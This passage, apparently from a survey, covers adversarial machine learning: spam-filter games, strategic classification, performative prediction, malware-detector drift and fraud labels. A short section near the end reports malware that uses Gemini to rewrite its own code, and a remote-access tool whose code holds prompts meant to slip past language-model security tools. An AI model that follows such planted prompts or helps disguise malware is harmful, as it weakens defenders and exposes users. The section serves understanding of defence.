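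The calculation is difficult because the defender has to solve the spammer's problem for every filter she considers. Even the simplest version, with everything linear, is NP-hard. Brückner and Scheffer made it manageable by letting the spammer move a message anywhere in the space of features, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. His best reply is then to shift each message along the direction of the filter's weights. This combines the two problems into one, which standard software can solve to at least a local optimum.

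They tested the method on four email archives, training on small samples of the oldest messages and testing on the rest in date order. On three archives, each covering between about three and seven years, their two best Stackelberg filters were more accurate than filters that ignored the adversary. On the fourth, which covered about three months, the Stackelberg filters gained little, probably because the mail had hardly changed. Across all four, the version with a logistic loss was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Compared with a Nash model, it was significantly better in 16 and significantly worse in 14.

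The spammers in these archives were not reacting to the filters under test. The results suggest that planning for an opponent's reply can help when spam changes for other reasons, but they don't show how a Stackelberg filter would do once spammers had studied it.

### When honest people also adapt

People with no criminal intent also adjust to classifiers. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success. Parents who find out can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read.

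In one game-theoretic model, a "Jury" publishes a classifier f that outputs +1 to accept and −1 to reject. A "Contestant" with features x then presents the features y that maximize f(y) − c(x, y), where c is the cost of changing x to y. Acceptance raises f by 2, so a Contestant who would be rejected changes his features only if doing so costs less than 2. The Jury wants f(y) to match the correct label for x.

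Hardt and colleagues found an efficient solution for what they call separable costs:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Books have this kind of cost, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. With such costs, an optimal rule for the Jury is to score everyone on the scale c₂ and accept those above a cut-off. The algorithm tries different cut-offs on labelled examples, counts errors as if everyone who can profitably reach the cut-off does so, and keeps the cut-off with the fewest errors. In effect, the Jury raises the cut-off by the amount that people will raise their scores to reach it.

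An invented example shows what moving the threshold involves. A website gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100 and flags accounts that score above 50. There are 10 accounts at each point on the scale. All 500 accounts above 50 belong to attackers, and all 500 below belong to honest users. Lowering a score costs 1 per point, and avoiding the flag is worth 15. Attackers with scores up to 65 therefore lower their scores to 50, and 150 of them avoid the flag.

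If the website instead flags scores above 35, attackers can profitably lower their scores enough to avoid being flagged only if they start at 50 or less, so none escape. This restores the intended cutoff, but honest users who score between 35 and 50 are now wrongly flagged.

| Flag scores above | Attackers who escape | Honest users flagged, if they cannot adjust | Total points honest users must shed, if they can adjust |
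|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 40 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| 35 | 0 | 150 | 1,125 |

If only attackers adjust, as in the game of Dalvi and colleagues, every row has 150 errors, and lowering the threshold just replaces escaped attackers with false alarms. Most real systems have many more honest users than attackers, which makes this a bad exchange. With ten honest users for each attacker, a threshold of 35 would produce 1,500 false alarms to stop 150 attackers. If everyone adjusts, as Hardt and colleagues assume, a threshold of 35 classifies every account correctly, but only because honest users between 35 and 50 spend effort lowering their scores.

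Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden and define it as the average cost, to people who deserve a good outcome, of getting one. In the example it rises from zero to 2.25 points per honest user. They prove, for a broad class of costs, that any threshold more accurate than the ordinary one after people adapt also imposes a higher burden. The Stackelberg solution is the most accurate, so it has the highest burden of the thresholds an institution would sensibly consider. Nash equilibria cover a range of thresholds that ends at the Stackelberg solution, and the others in that range impose a lower burden on honest people.

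The burden can also fall unevenly. If some honest users in the example lose 2 for every point they shed, a benefit of 15 justifies shedding at most 7.5 points, so those between 42.5 and 50 stay flagged. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. In their simulations, raising the lender's threshold to protect against gaming widened the gap in burden between the two groups. They suggest that institutions choose a threshold between the ordinary one and the Stackelberg one, or raise it gradually as people learn how the classifier works.

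### Random thresholds

A random rule can do better than any fixed threshold in the example. Suppose the website flags nobody below 42.5 and everybody above 57.5, and that between those scores the probability of a flag rises by one fifteenth per point. Lowering a score by one point still reduces the payoff by 1, but the smaller chance of a flag now adds one fifteenth of 15, which is also 1, so nobody gains by doing it. On average, about 19 attackers escape and the website flags about 19 honest users, for a total of about 38 errors instead of 150.

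*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) uses a similar example, also with a cut at 50, to study what randomness can achieve. The random rule is hard to keep to. As long as nobody moves, a sharp cut at 50 would make no errors, so the website has a reason to switch to one. Attackers would then start moving again.

Randomness can also arise when neither side can commit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) analyses a game in which the attacker and defender move simultaneously. A visitor to the system is an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user. The attacker gains a reward R(v) from each behaviour v and loses c_d if detected. The defender loses what the attacker gains, plus c_fa for each false alarm. Usually neither player can settle on one fixed choice, because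 if the defender always used the same threshold, the attacker would stay just below it, and the defender would then want to lower it.

In equilibrium the defender picks a threshold at random and flags behaviour whose reward to an attacker would be at or above it. More rewarding attacks therefore face a higher risk of detection. The risk rises just fast enough that all the attacks in use pay equally well, so the attacker has no favourite. He chooses among them in proportion to how often ordinary users behave in the same way:

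α(v) = [(1 − p) / p] × [c_fa / c_d] × P_N(v)

Here α(v) is the probability that an attacker chooses behaviour v, and P_N(v) is the probability that an ordinary user does. The formula holds for behaviour that the defender sometimes but not always flags. When the attacker follows it, the defender's expected gain from flagging v equals the expected loss from false alarms. If the attacker used v more often, the defender would always flag it.

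This result also simplifies the defender's task. With 20 possible behaviours, there are more than a million ways to decide which ones to flag, but she needs to consider only 21 thresholds. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps his reward even if the defender detects him. They note that this suits malicious apps that make money before a store removes them, but not spam, since a blocked message earns nothing. The players also move only once, whereas a spammer who faces a random threshold could resend the same message in the hope of meeting a more lenient one.

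### People who react without wishing the model harm

Some people, like the film viewers mentioned earlier, react to a model without attacking it, which is a middle case between passive shift and an adversary. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate that makes default more likely. The paper uses D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, which is the same idea as Q(f).

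In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted a 50% default rate, and each extra percentage point in the prediction raises the true rate by a tenth of a point. The bank first predicts 50%, and 70% default. It retrains and predicts 70%, and 72% default. It then predicts 72%, and 72.2% default. The figures soon settle at about 72.2%, where the prediction matches the default rate it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

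A stable model doesn't always have the lowest error. If the bank minimized its average squared error while allowing for its own influence, it would predict 75%, and 72.5% would default. The higher prediction causes more people to default, which makes the outcome slightly more predictable and so reduces the bank's error. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest error on the data that it brings about. When the people affected are gaming the classifier, this is the Stackelberg solution.

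Whether retraining settles down depends mainly on how strongly people react. Perdomo and colleagues call the reaction ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

The left-hand side is the earth mover's distance, the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other, counting how much probability has to move and how far. The condition means that similar models must produce similar data. Repeated retraining on fresh data then converges to a single stable model if:

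ε < γ / β

Here γ measures how steeply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example that factor is one tenth. The stable model is also close to the performative optimum if the reaction is weak and the loss doesn't change too abruptly with the data.

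If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the simplest counterexample, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The spammers modeled by Dalvi and colleagues behave similarly. A small change in the filter's weights can change which words are most innocent, and every spammer then switches to the new words at once.

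*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can converge under stronger reactions when only some of the data respond to the model. If at least half of the data don't respond, the limit on ε doubles. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) gives conditions under which retraining also converges when engineers prepare each new model for the worst distribution within a set distance of the latest data. This gives some protection if they have measured the reaction imperfectly.

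An adaptive adversary can break a more basic assumption, which Perdomo and colleagues require: that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Borrowers may react to interest rates that consistently, at least for a while. But a spammer who has found a new trick since a filter was last used will not react to it as he did before. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats Stackelberg games as a special case of performative prediction, but that works only while the follower's costs and options stay the same.

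### Unknown payoffs

All these calculations require figures for the opponent's gains and costs. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020) points out that Stackelberg prediction games assume the defender knows the adversary's costs and possible actions perfectly. In the website example, suppose honest users can't adjust and escaping the flag is actually worth 25 to attackers. A threshold of 35 then lets 100 attackers through and flags 150 honest users. If escape is actually worth only 5, a threshold of 45 would have stopped every attacker and flagged 100 fewer honest users.

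Moderate errors in the cost function may not matter much. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that they meant to be only roughly right. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. But the defence may also change the costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies a firm that is unsure how its current decisions will affect the future cost of gaming. For example, if a filter drives spammers to write software for disguising messages, every later disguise becomes easier.

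The opponent may also lack information. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models people who know only roughly which classifier they face, and proves that finding the best reply can take exponentially many queries. This is weak protection, because an attacker can succeed with a reply that is good enough, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers did.

Adversarial risk analysis uses probabilities in place of the attacker payoffs that the defender doesn't know. In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) consider it unrealistic that players in a security contest would know each other's payoffs. Their defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible goals and beliefs, uses these to simulate many attackers, and works out the best attack for each one. She then estimates the probability that message x will be turned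 into x′ as the share of simulated attackers who would make that change. The rest of the calculation is like the defender's reply in the game of Dalvi and colleagues, where each attack probability is 0 or 1.

The same idea changes the decision in the website example. Suppose the value of escaping is equally likely to be 5, 15 or 25, and honest users can't adjust. The average value is still 15, but the thresholds no longer all tie. A threshold of 35 produces about 183 errors on average, while 45 and 50 both produce 150. A defender who used only the average value would have no reason to avoid 35.

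This makes the defender's uncertainty explicit, but she still has to get the probabilities from somewhere. An attacker's best move also depends on what he believes about the classifier, so she has to estimate those beliefs too. Naveiro and colleagues assume that she can list every possible attack on a given message.

### Several opponents and unexpected moves

A real filter faces many different spammers, but most of these games have only one adversary. Dritsoula and colleagues note that a second type of attacker would change their game significantly. Li and Vorobeychik allow for many adversaries by treating each malicious message in the training data as the ideal message of a separate adversary, who changes it only as much as he must to evade the filter. Solving the resulting game exactly is slow, even after they group similar adversaries.

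Their faster method trains a classifier, generates the adversaries' best evasions of it, adds these to the training data and repeats. If the process converges, it minimizes an upper bound on the defender's loss against the modelled adversaries. Unlike Lowd and Meek's single retraining on disguised spam, this method has the simulated adversaries respond to each new classifier.

Many realistic games are too hard to solve exactly. Hardt and colleagues proved that when costs are not separable, even approximating the best classifier can be NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the global optimum in strategic classification as intractable and considers local optima instead. However, *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) gives a fast method for finding the global optimum when the predictor is linear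 and the loss is squared error. The opponent in that game can only shift numerical features at a cost that depends on distance, which is much simpler than rewriting an email.

Distance can also be a poor measure of how much a change hurts the adversary. Li and Vorobeychik point out that the usual cost functions don't account for substitutions. Replacing a word with a synonym counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, but it may not hurt the spammer at all, because the advertisement still works. They therefore group equivalent features and assign a small penalty to swaps within a group. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) instead uses a manipulation graph, which links each input to the others that a person could turn it into. The graph can represent irregular sets of options, and related work drops the assumption that the defender knows the graph.

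Even a graph with unknown links covers only the features that the classifier uses. No game about adding or replacing words includes reputation hijacking, for example. A defender can add it to the model once she has seen it, but by then spammers have already used it. Dalvi and colleagues wrote that classifiers of this kind would always need regular human intervention because adversaries are "resourceful and unpredictable".

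## Why do malware detectors lose accuracy, and how much of the loss is evasion?

Malware authors have much the same incentive to evade detection as spammers, because malicious software earns nothing if a security product blocks it. Detectors trained on past malware also lose accuracy quickly, but evasion may not account for all of the loss. Large archives record when each malicious file appeared, so researchers can measure the loss well, though its causes are much harder to establish.

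### How a learned detector works

Much of the research uses Android apps, because a public archive called AndroZoo holds millions of them with dates. Drebin, a detector that many later studies copy, examines an app without running it. It lists what the app's files contain, such as the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. Each possible item is a feature, xᵢ, which equals 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. Training gives each feature a weight, wᵢ, and Drebin flags the app as malware if the total exceeds a threshold:

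score = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

This is a linear rule, like the naive Bayes spam filter, but it can have more than two million features. A feature that no training app contained has no weight, so the detector ignores it. If new malware relies on such features, or on ones that were common in the harmless training apps, its score stays low and the detector misses it.

Researchers call Drebin's features static. Other detectors use dynamic features, which record what an app does when it runs in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), or graph features, which describe the calls between parts of the program.

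Nobody can inspect millions of apps by hand, so the labels usually come from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. Android studies commonly count an app as benign if no product flags it and as malicious if at least four do, and leave out the rest.

### What random test sets hid

Many studies tested detectors by ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide their apps at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. The detector can therefore train on apps that are newer than the ones it is tested on. Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code, and a random split puts some members of nearly every family in the training data. In real use, a detector has to classify programs from new families without having seen any of their members.

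In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) set three conditions for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app. The benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates, or a detector can separate them by spotting functions that only newer versions of Android offer. The share of malware in the test set must match its share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android, although estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

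They applied these conditions to Drebin and to MaMaDroid, which models the sequence of an app's function calls, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test design | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
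| Correct time order, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Correct time order, 90% malware in training and testing | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Pendlebury and colleagues conclude that biased experimental designs had hidden losses of up to 50%. As the bottom row shows, an unrealistic class ratio can hide the loss even when the dates are in order. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps. Among 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, for a precision of 64% and an F1 of 0.71. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, it raises 720 correct alarms and only 5 false ones. Its F1 rises to 0.89, although it is no better at telling malware from benign apps.

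Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, on apps from 2014 and tested them on each of the following 48 months. To sum up performance over N months, they used a measure from the original study called area under time (AUT):

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ ½ [F1(k) + F1(k + 1)], for k from 1 to N − 1

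A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7, and one that scores 1 every month has an AUT of 1. Drebin and DeepDrebin had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84 in cross-validation, but their AUTs over the 48 months were 0.50 and 0.49.

Accepting more false alarms to catch more malware did not solve the problem. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data to 55%, the detector missed 10,409 malicious apps over the four years instead of 13,251, but its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053. Its AUT reached only 0.51.

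The decline was also uneven. Drebin's AUT was 0.31 in the first quarter of 2017, 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and 0.14 the next quarter. Nobody retrained the model in between, so the rise to 0.55 must have come from a change in which apps were circulating. That rise would be surprising if malware had simply moved steadily away from the training data. Kan and colleagues also found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps.

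### A reaction to which detector?

Some researchers define decay in a way that already assumes evasion. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, look for early signs of drift in Windows malware. In one of their two tests, they assume that drift shows up as a fall in accuracy, reasoning that attackers modify malware to avoid detection. That assumption is reasonable for testing a warning signal, but the test can't show why accuracy fell.

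*TESSERACT* trained its detectors on archived apps after all the test apps had appeared, so no malware author could have been responding to those particular models. This rules out evasion in the strict sense, and under the counterfactual test the entire loss is passive shift.

However, malware authors may well have been evading Google's checks or popular antivirus products that rely on similar features. If so, the tested detectors are in the same position as the small vendor described earlier. It is more useful to ask how much of the decay would have happened if nobody had been trying to evade any detector.

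### Three reasons for malware to change

Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012), in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, distinguish three kinds of malware evolution. Natural evolution comes from ordinary programming, such as adding functions, fixing bugs and adapting to new systems. Environmental evolution comes from changes in programming tools. A new compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, can produce a different file from the same source code. Polymorphic evolution comes from automated disguise. Malware authors use programs called packers to compress or encrypt the malicious code, often with a new random key each time, so one program can produce thousands of different-looking files.

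Only polymorphic evolution is evasive by definition, but natural evolution can also include evasion, because malware writers build it into the program itself. For example, Agobot, a malware kit that Singh and colleagues used to check their method, let its users switch on a function that disabled antivirus software.

Singh and colleagues then examined more than 3,500 Windows files from three malware families, spanning over five years, that an antivirus company had already unpacked. They compared pairs of successive processor instructions and found almost no drift. They also trained four kinds of classifier on older and on newer files. Three were at least 98.6% accurate with either training set, but the fourth did much worse with the newer one.

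This suggests that in these families the disguise changed a great deal while the malicious program changed very little. But many of the files appear to be repackaged copies of a few originals. In the Agent family, for instance, 795 files had the same creation time. The benign examples were Windows XP system files, which are probably easy to tell from malware. Singh and colleagues warn against applying the result to most malware.

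Android apps also change for other reasons. In *Fast & Furious*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022) tracked which terms in the apps' files were prominent enough for a detector to use as features, and linked changes in this set to recurring trends among attackers and to updates of Android itself. Terms related to text messages repeatedly entered and left the set, which they attribute to an arms race between Google and attackers over permission to send messages. Google's defence was an operating system rule, so attackers would have had to adapt to it even without learned detectors.

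### Two families and most of the drop

In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023), Chow, Kan and colleagues investigated which apps caused the decay. They used an extension of the original *TESSERACT* dataset, covering Android apps from 2014 to 2018, and kept only its five largest malware families. They trained their base detector, a linear model with Drebin's features, on the first six months of data.

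For every later month, they also trained two "oracle" detectors using some of that month's apps. They split the month's apps in half and tested the base detector and both oracles on one half. The full oracle trained on the original data plus the other half, while the malware-only oracle trained on the original data plus only the malicious apps in that other half. If the full oracle does much better than the base detector, the month's apps have changed in ways that affect detection. If it also does much better than the malware-only oracle, changes in benign apps are part of the problem.

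The two oracles performed about equally well, so changes in benign apps contributed little to the loss. The base detector fell furthest behind the full oracle in months 25, 31 and 52, and almost all the malware responsible for these gaps belonged to two families, Airpush and Dnotua. Dnotua was absent from the first six months and became common from month 31. When Chow and colleagues added early Dnotua apps to the training data, detection improved markedly over the rest of the period, although some drops remained.

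They also trained a separate detector on each family's early apps and measured how much of the same family it caught later.

| Family | Share of its later apps caught after training on its early ones |
|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% |
| Dnotua | 99% |
| Dowgin | 84% |
| Airpush | 51% |
| Kuguo | 37% |

Dnotua caused a large loss of accuracy when it arrived but then barely changed. If its authors had kept adjusting it to evade these features, a detector trained on its first months should have become less effective. Kuguo did change, but a detector trained only on Dowgin caught 94% of later Kuguo apps. An author trying to escape detection would have little reason to make an app look like another well-known family, so Kuguo's change is hard to explain as evasion.

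Airpush is a more plausible case of evasion, since it existed from the start and the features that identified it changed. But the features that became important were mainly web addresses for Google's app store, Google's tag manager and Airpush's own servers. Airpush was an advertising network, and apps that carried its code could have changed when the company updated its software, though evasion can't be ruled out from the data.

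A new family therefore does not prove that anyone reacted to a detector. Its authors may be new to crime, may have found a new way to make money, or may have copied available code. Evasion can still affect which new families become common. Suppose 100 groups each release a new family without studying any detector, and security products happen to miss five of them. Those five spread, and the other 95 mostly disappear. This selection would leave an archive with a lot of malware that evades the detectors in use, even though no author had tried to evade them.

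The study covers only five of 177 families. The archive may also reflect when its operators collected apps, as well as when criminals released them, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drift they explain could be a product of data collection.

### Twelve years of Android malware

In larger archives, too, most of the loss comes from missed malware. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because AndroZoo had too few usable entries for that year. They trained on apps from 2013 and 2014. The table shows results for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.

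| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 2% | 3% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 51% | 2% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64% | 1% |

Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of benign and malicious apps, which would raise F1 above what a realistic ratio would give, but the share of malware missed does not depend on the ratio. The false-alarm rate fell. As with spam, a change confined to the malicious class is only weak evidence of an adversary. About 150,000 of the roughly 370,000 malicious apps had no family label, so an analysis by family would leave out a large part of the archive.

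Disguising an app's code should do less damage to a detector that watches what the app does. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test, with static, dynamic and graph features for the same 858,859 apps. With static features, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.92 on apps from the training period to 0.40 on apps from nearby later years and 0.36 on apps from more distant years. Over the same periods, it fell from 0.85 to 0.35 and then 0.25 with dynamic features, and from 0.92 to 0.33 and then 0.30 with graph features.

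Disguised code alone would not explain this pattern, because the apps' recorded behaviour became just as unfamiliar. But some malware may hide its behaviour when it detects a sandbox, and the selection of apps may also have affected the result. Kamol and colleagues began with about 1.5 million apps and kept only those from which they could extract all three kinds of features. Apps built to break analysis tools would be among the most likely to be excluded. Haque and colleagues mention one such app, SoumniBot, which scrambles the file that declares an Android app's components and permissions.

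### Files that every antivirus product missed

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing age and evasion directly. They assembled more than 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained a LightGBM detector on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on three sets of malicious files, each combined with the same 303,000 benign files from the last 12 weeks.

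The first set was the ordinary malware of those 12 weeks. The second contained only malware from families that were absent from the training data. The third, which Joyce and colleagues call the challenge set, contained 6,315 files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five products flagged when VirusTotal rescanned them at least 30 days later.

The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Lowering a detector's threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of files that are malicious.

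| Malicious files in the test | Number | Precision-recall area | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malware 1 to 12 weeks newer than the training data | 303,000 | 0.9971 | 0.50 |
| New families only | 2,709 | 0.8992 | 0.01 |
| Missed at first by every antivirus product | 6,315 | 0.5722 | 0.02 |

A few weeks of ordinary change therefore did almost no harm, but files that had evaded other products were much harder to detect. The gap between 0.9971 and 0.5722 exaggerates the difference because the two test sets have different ratios of malicious to benign files. On the ordinary test files, the detector caught 94.48% of malware at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of benign files (3,030 files). With 303,000 malicious files, that gives a precision of about 99%. With the same benign files and detection rate but only 6,315 malicious files, precision would have been about 66%.

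The new families provide a better comparison. Scores were far higher on them than on the challenge set, although they had even fewer malicious files, which should have lowered the scores further. So novelty alone seems to have been less of an obstacle than whatever made the challenge files hard to detect.

Another measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random benign one, and it doesn't depend on the class ratio. It fell from 0.9969 on ordinary malware to 0.9542 on the challenge set. The detector therefore misranked about 0.3% of malicious-benign pairs with ordinary malware and 4.6% with the challenge set, around fifteen times as many. Joyce and colleagues give more weight to the area under the precision-recall curve, because a detector with a high ROC area can still produce far more false alarms than correct detections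 when malware is rare.

The challenge files came from all 64 weeks of collection, including the 52 weeks of training data, so their age doesn't explain the poor result. Part of the explanation is that they were selected because other products had missed them. Some of those products also use machine learning, and a detector that learns from similar files would be likely to miss the same ones. Joyce and colleagues did not establish why each file had escaped detection. Some malware authors had probably tested their files against antivirus products before release, but other files may just have been rare or unusual.

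### Putting a number on evasion

None of these studies gives a percentage for the share of decay caused by evasion of detectors in general, and their data are not enough to calculate one. Evasion of the particular models they tested caused none of the decay. Drift Forensics attributes most of one dataset's loss to two families and little to benign apps, but either family could have become common for commercial reasons, by selection or through deliberate disguise. EMBER2024 shows that evasive files are hard to detect, but not how common they are. Joyce and colleagues describe malware that escapes every product as rare.

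The most successful evasion is also missing from the labels. If a malicious file still evades every antivirus product when researchers label the data, they label it benign. A new detector that also misses the file is then scored as correct, so the evasion raises the detector's measured accuracy.

Archives of malware record when a file appeared, but usually not which detectors its author had tested it on, so better evidence would have to come from deployed products. A company could give randomly chosen groups of customers different detectors and see whether the malware reaching each group began to differ. It could also check whether features disappeared from malware soon after a detector update started to use them, as Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman did with spam tricks at Hotmail.

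### Malware that rewrites itself

Packers have automatically disguised malware for many years, and some attackers are now trying to do this with language models. In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, a program that installs other malware. It prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's source code and saves the disguised version. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, one variant had Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour.

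The hourly rewrite is more like packing than like the spammer's attack in Lowd and Meek's experiments, because the program changes on a schedule, whether or not anything has detected it. The spammer learned from each message that the filter blocked. Rewriting can defeat a detector that looks for known pieces of code, but the program still has to contact Gemini and install its payload, and a defender can watch for both.

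Such malware appeared to be rare when Google reported on it. Google called it "still nascent", and parts of PROMPTFLUX's code were inactive. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to speed up reconnaissance, deception and malware development, but it still referred to "early indicators" and proofs of concept. Neither report estimates what share of malware uses AI to rewrite itself. Such malware probably explains little of the accuracy that detectors lose on archives ending in 2025.

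Google's list also includes FRUITSHELL, a publicly available program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Google has seen it used in real operations. Its code contains prompts meant to get it past security tools that use language models. Those prompts would serve no purpose if defenders did not use such tools, so here the code itself is evidence that attackers are reacting to the defence.

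## What is different about fraud, where the model decides which cases are checked?

A bank finds out quickly whether a payment was fraudulent only if its own system selected that payment for a check, so the model influences which of its mistakes the bank discovers. The bank can't rescan old payments years later and score every model on the same archive, as malware researchers can with files.

### From payment request to label

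Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on the one their industrial partner used. When someone tries to pay, a terminal runs checks, including on the PIN and the available balance. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, then deny payments that look clearly fraudulent, and the rest go through. Afterwards the system compares each authorized payment with the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and the location of the last purchase. More hand-written rules and a classifier then score the payment for risk. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the highest-scoring payments and block any card that a fraudster has used.

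Investigators can make only a limited number of calls, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues judge a model by its card precision:

card precision = fraudulent cards among those checked / number of cards checked

The calls produce labels within a day, but only for a tiny fraction of payments. Frauds that the model missed are found when cardholders read their statements and dispute a payment, which often leads to a chargeback, a forced refund from the merchant. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, for example a month, the system records it as genuine. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) instead describes fraud labels as arriving quickly and genuine labels as arriving only after a fixed period. That fits the frauds that investigators catch, but not those found only when a cardholder notices them.

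### How a successful fraud stays hidden

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision about a case determines whether anyone learns the true answer. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent, each on a different card. Investigators check 100 cards that the model selects and find 40 frauds. Fraudsters then find a method that the model scores as low-risk and use it to commit another 100 frauds a day. The investigators still find 40 frauds in 100 checks, so card precision (the share of checked cards with fraud) is unchanged, but the share of fraud they catch has fallen from 20% to 13%. The bank learns this only as disputes arrive over the following weeks. If neither the investigators nor the cardholder notices a fraud, it enters the training data as a genuine payment, just as malware that evades every antivirus product enters an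 archive as benign.

Blocked payments never get a reliable label, because the bank can't observe whether the cardholder would have disputed them. When a rule starts to block fewer payments, fraudsters may have given up or found a way around it. A bank could let a small random share of suspicious payments through to find out, but it would have to pay for the frauds among them.

Selective labels also make it harder to compare models. If the bank tests a new model on recent data, many of the payments it flags have no label yet, because the old model didn't flag them.

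### Learning from investigators and from late disputes

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested ways to handle this on online purchases by European cardholders. One dataset had 21.8 million transactions from September 2013 to January 2014, and the other had 54.8 million from August 2014 to May 2015. About 0.2% of the transactions were fraudulent. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after seven days, an optimistic delay if disputes take a month.

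The usual approach would be to train one classifier on all the labels available. But investigators' feedback covers a small number of recent, suspicious payments, and in a combined training set the much larger number of older payments outweighs it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one classifier on feedback and another on delayed labels, and averaged their estimates:

P(fraud | x) = ½ P_feedback(fraud | x) + ½ P_delayed(fraud | x)

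| Training method, 2014–2015 data | Fraudulent cards found per 100 checked |
|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 25 |
| All labels in one classifier | 25 |
| Feedback only | 32 |
| Separate classifiers, averaged | 37 |

The averaged model even beat a hypothetical classifier that had correct labels for every payment of the previous seven days, which found 30. However, the feedback classifier was the worst at ranking payments as a whole, because it had learned only from suspicious ones. A standard statistical correction for unrepresentative samples reduced the number of cards the feedback classifier found from 32 to 26. The correction gives less weight to overrepresented kinds of payment, which here were the likely frauds.

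Retraining on late labels alone helped surprisingly little. When labels arrived 15 days late, a classifier that was never updated found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 checks in the 2014–2015 data, and one retrained every day found 24. In the 2013 data, the figures were 20 and 24. The averaged model found 38 in both datasets. Precision peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, because more fraud makes it easier to fill 100 checks with real cases. A bank that watched only precision could mistake a wave of fraud for an improvement in its model.

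### Holidays, lockdowns and new kinds of fraud

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attribute the drift in their data to cardholders changing their habits, such as buying more and different things during holidays, and to fraudsters inventing new methods. Their experiments don't separate the two causes, and either can occur without anyone having studied the model.

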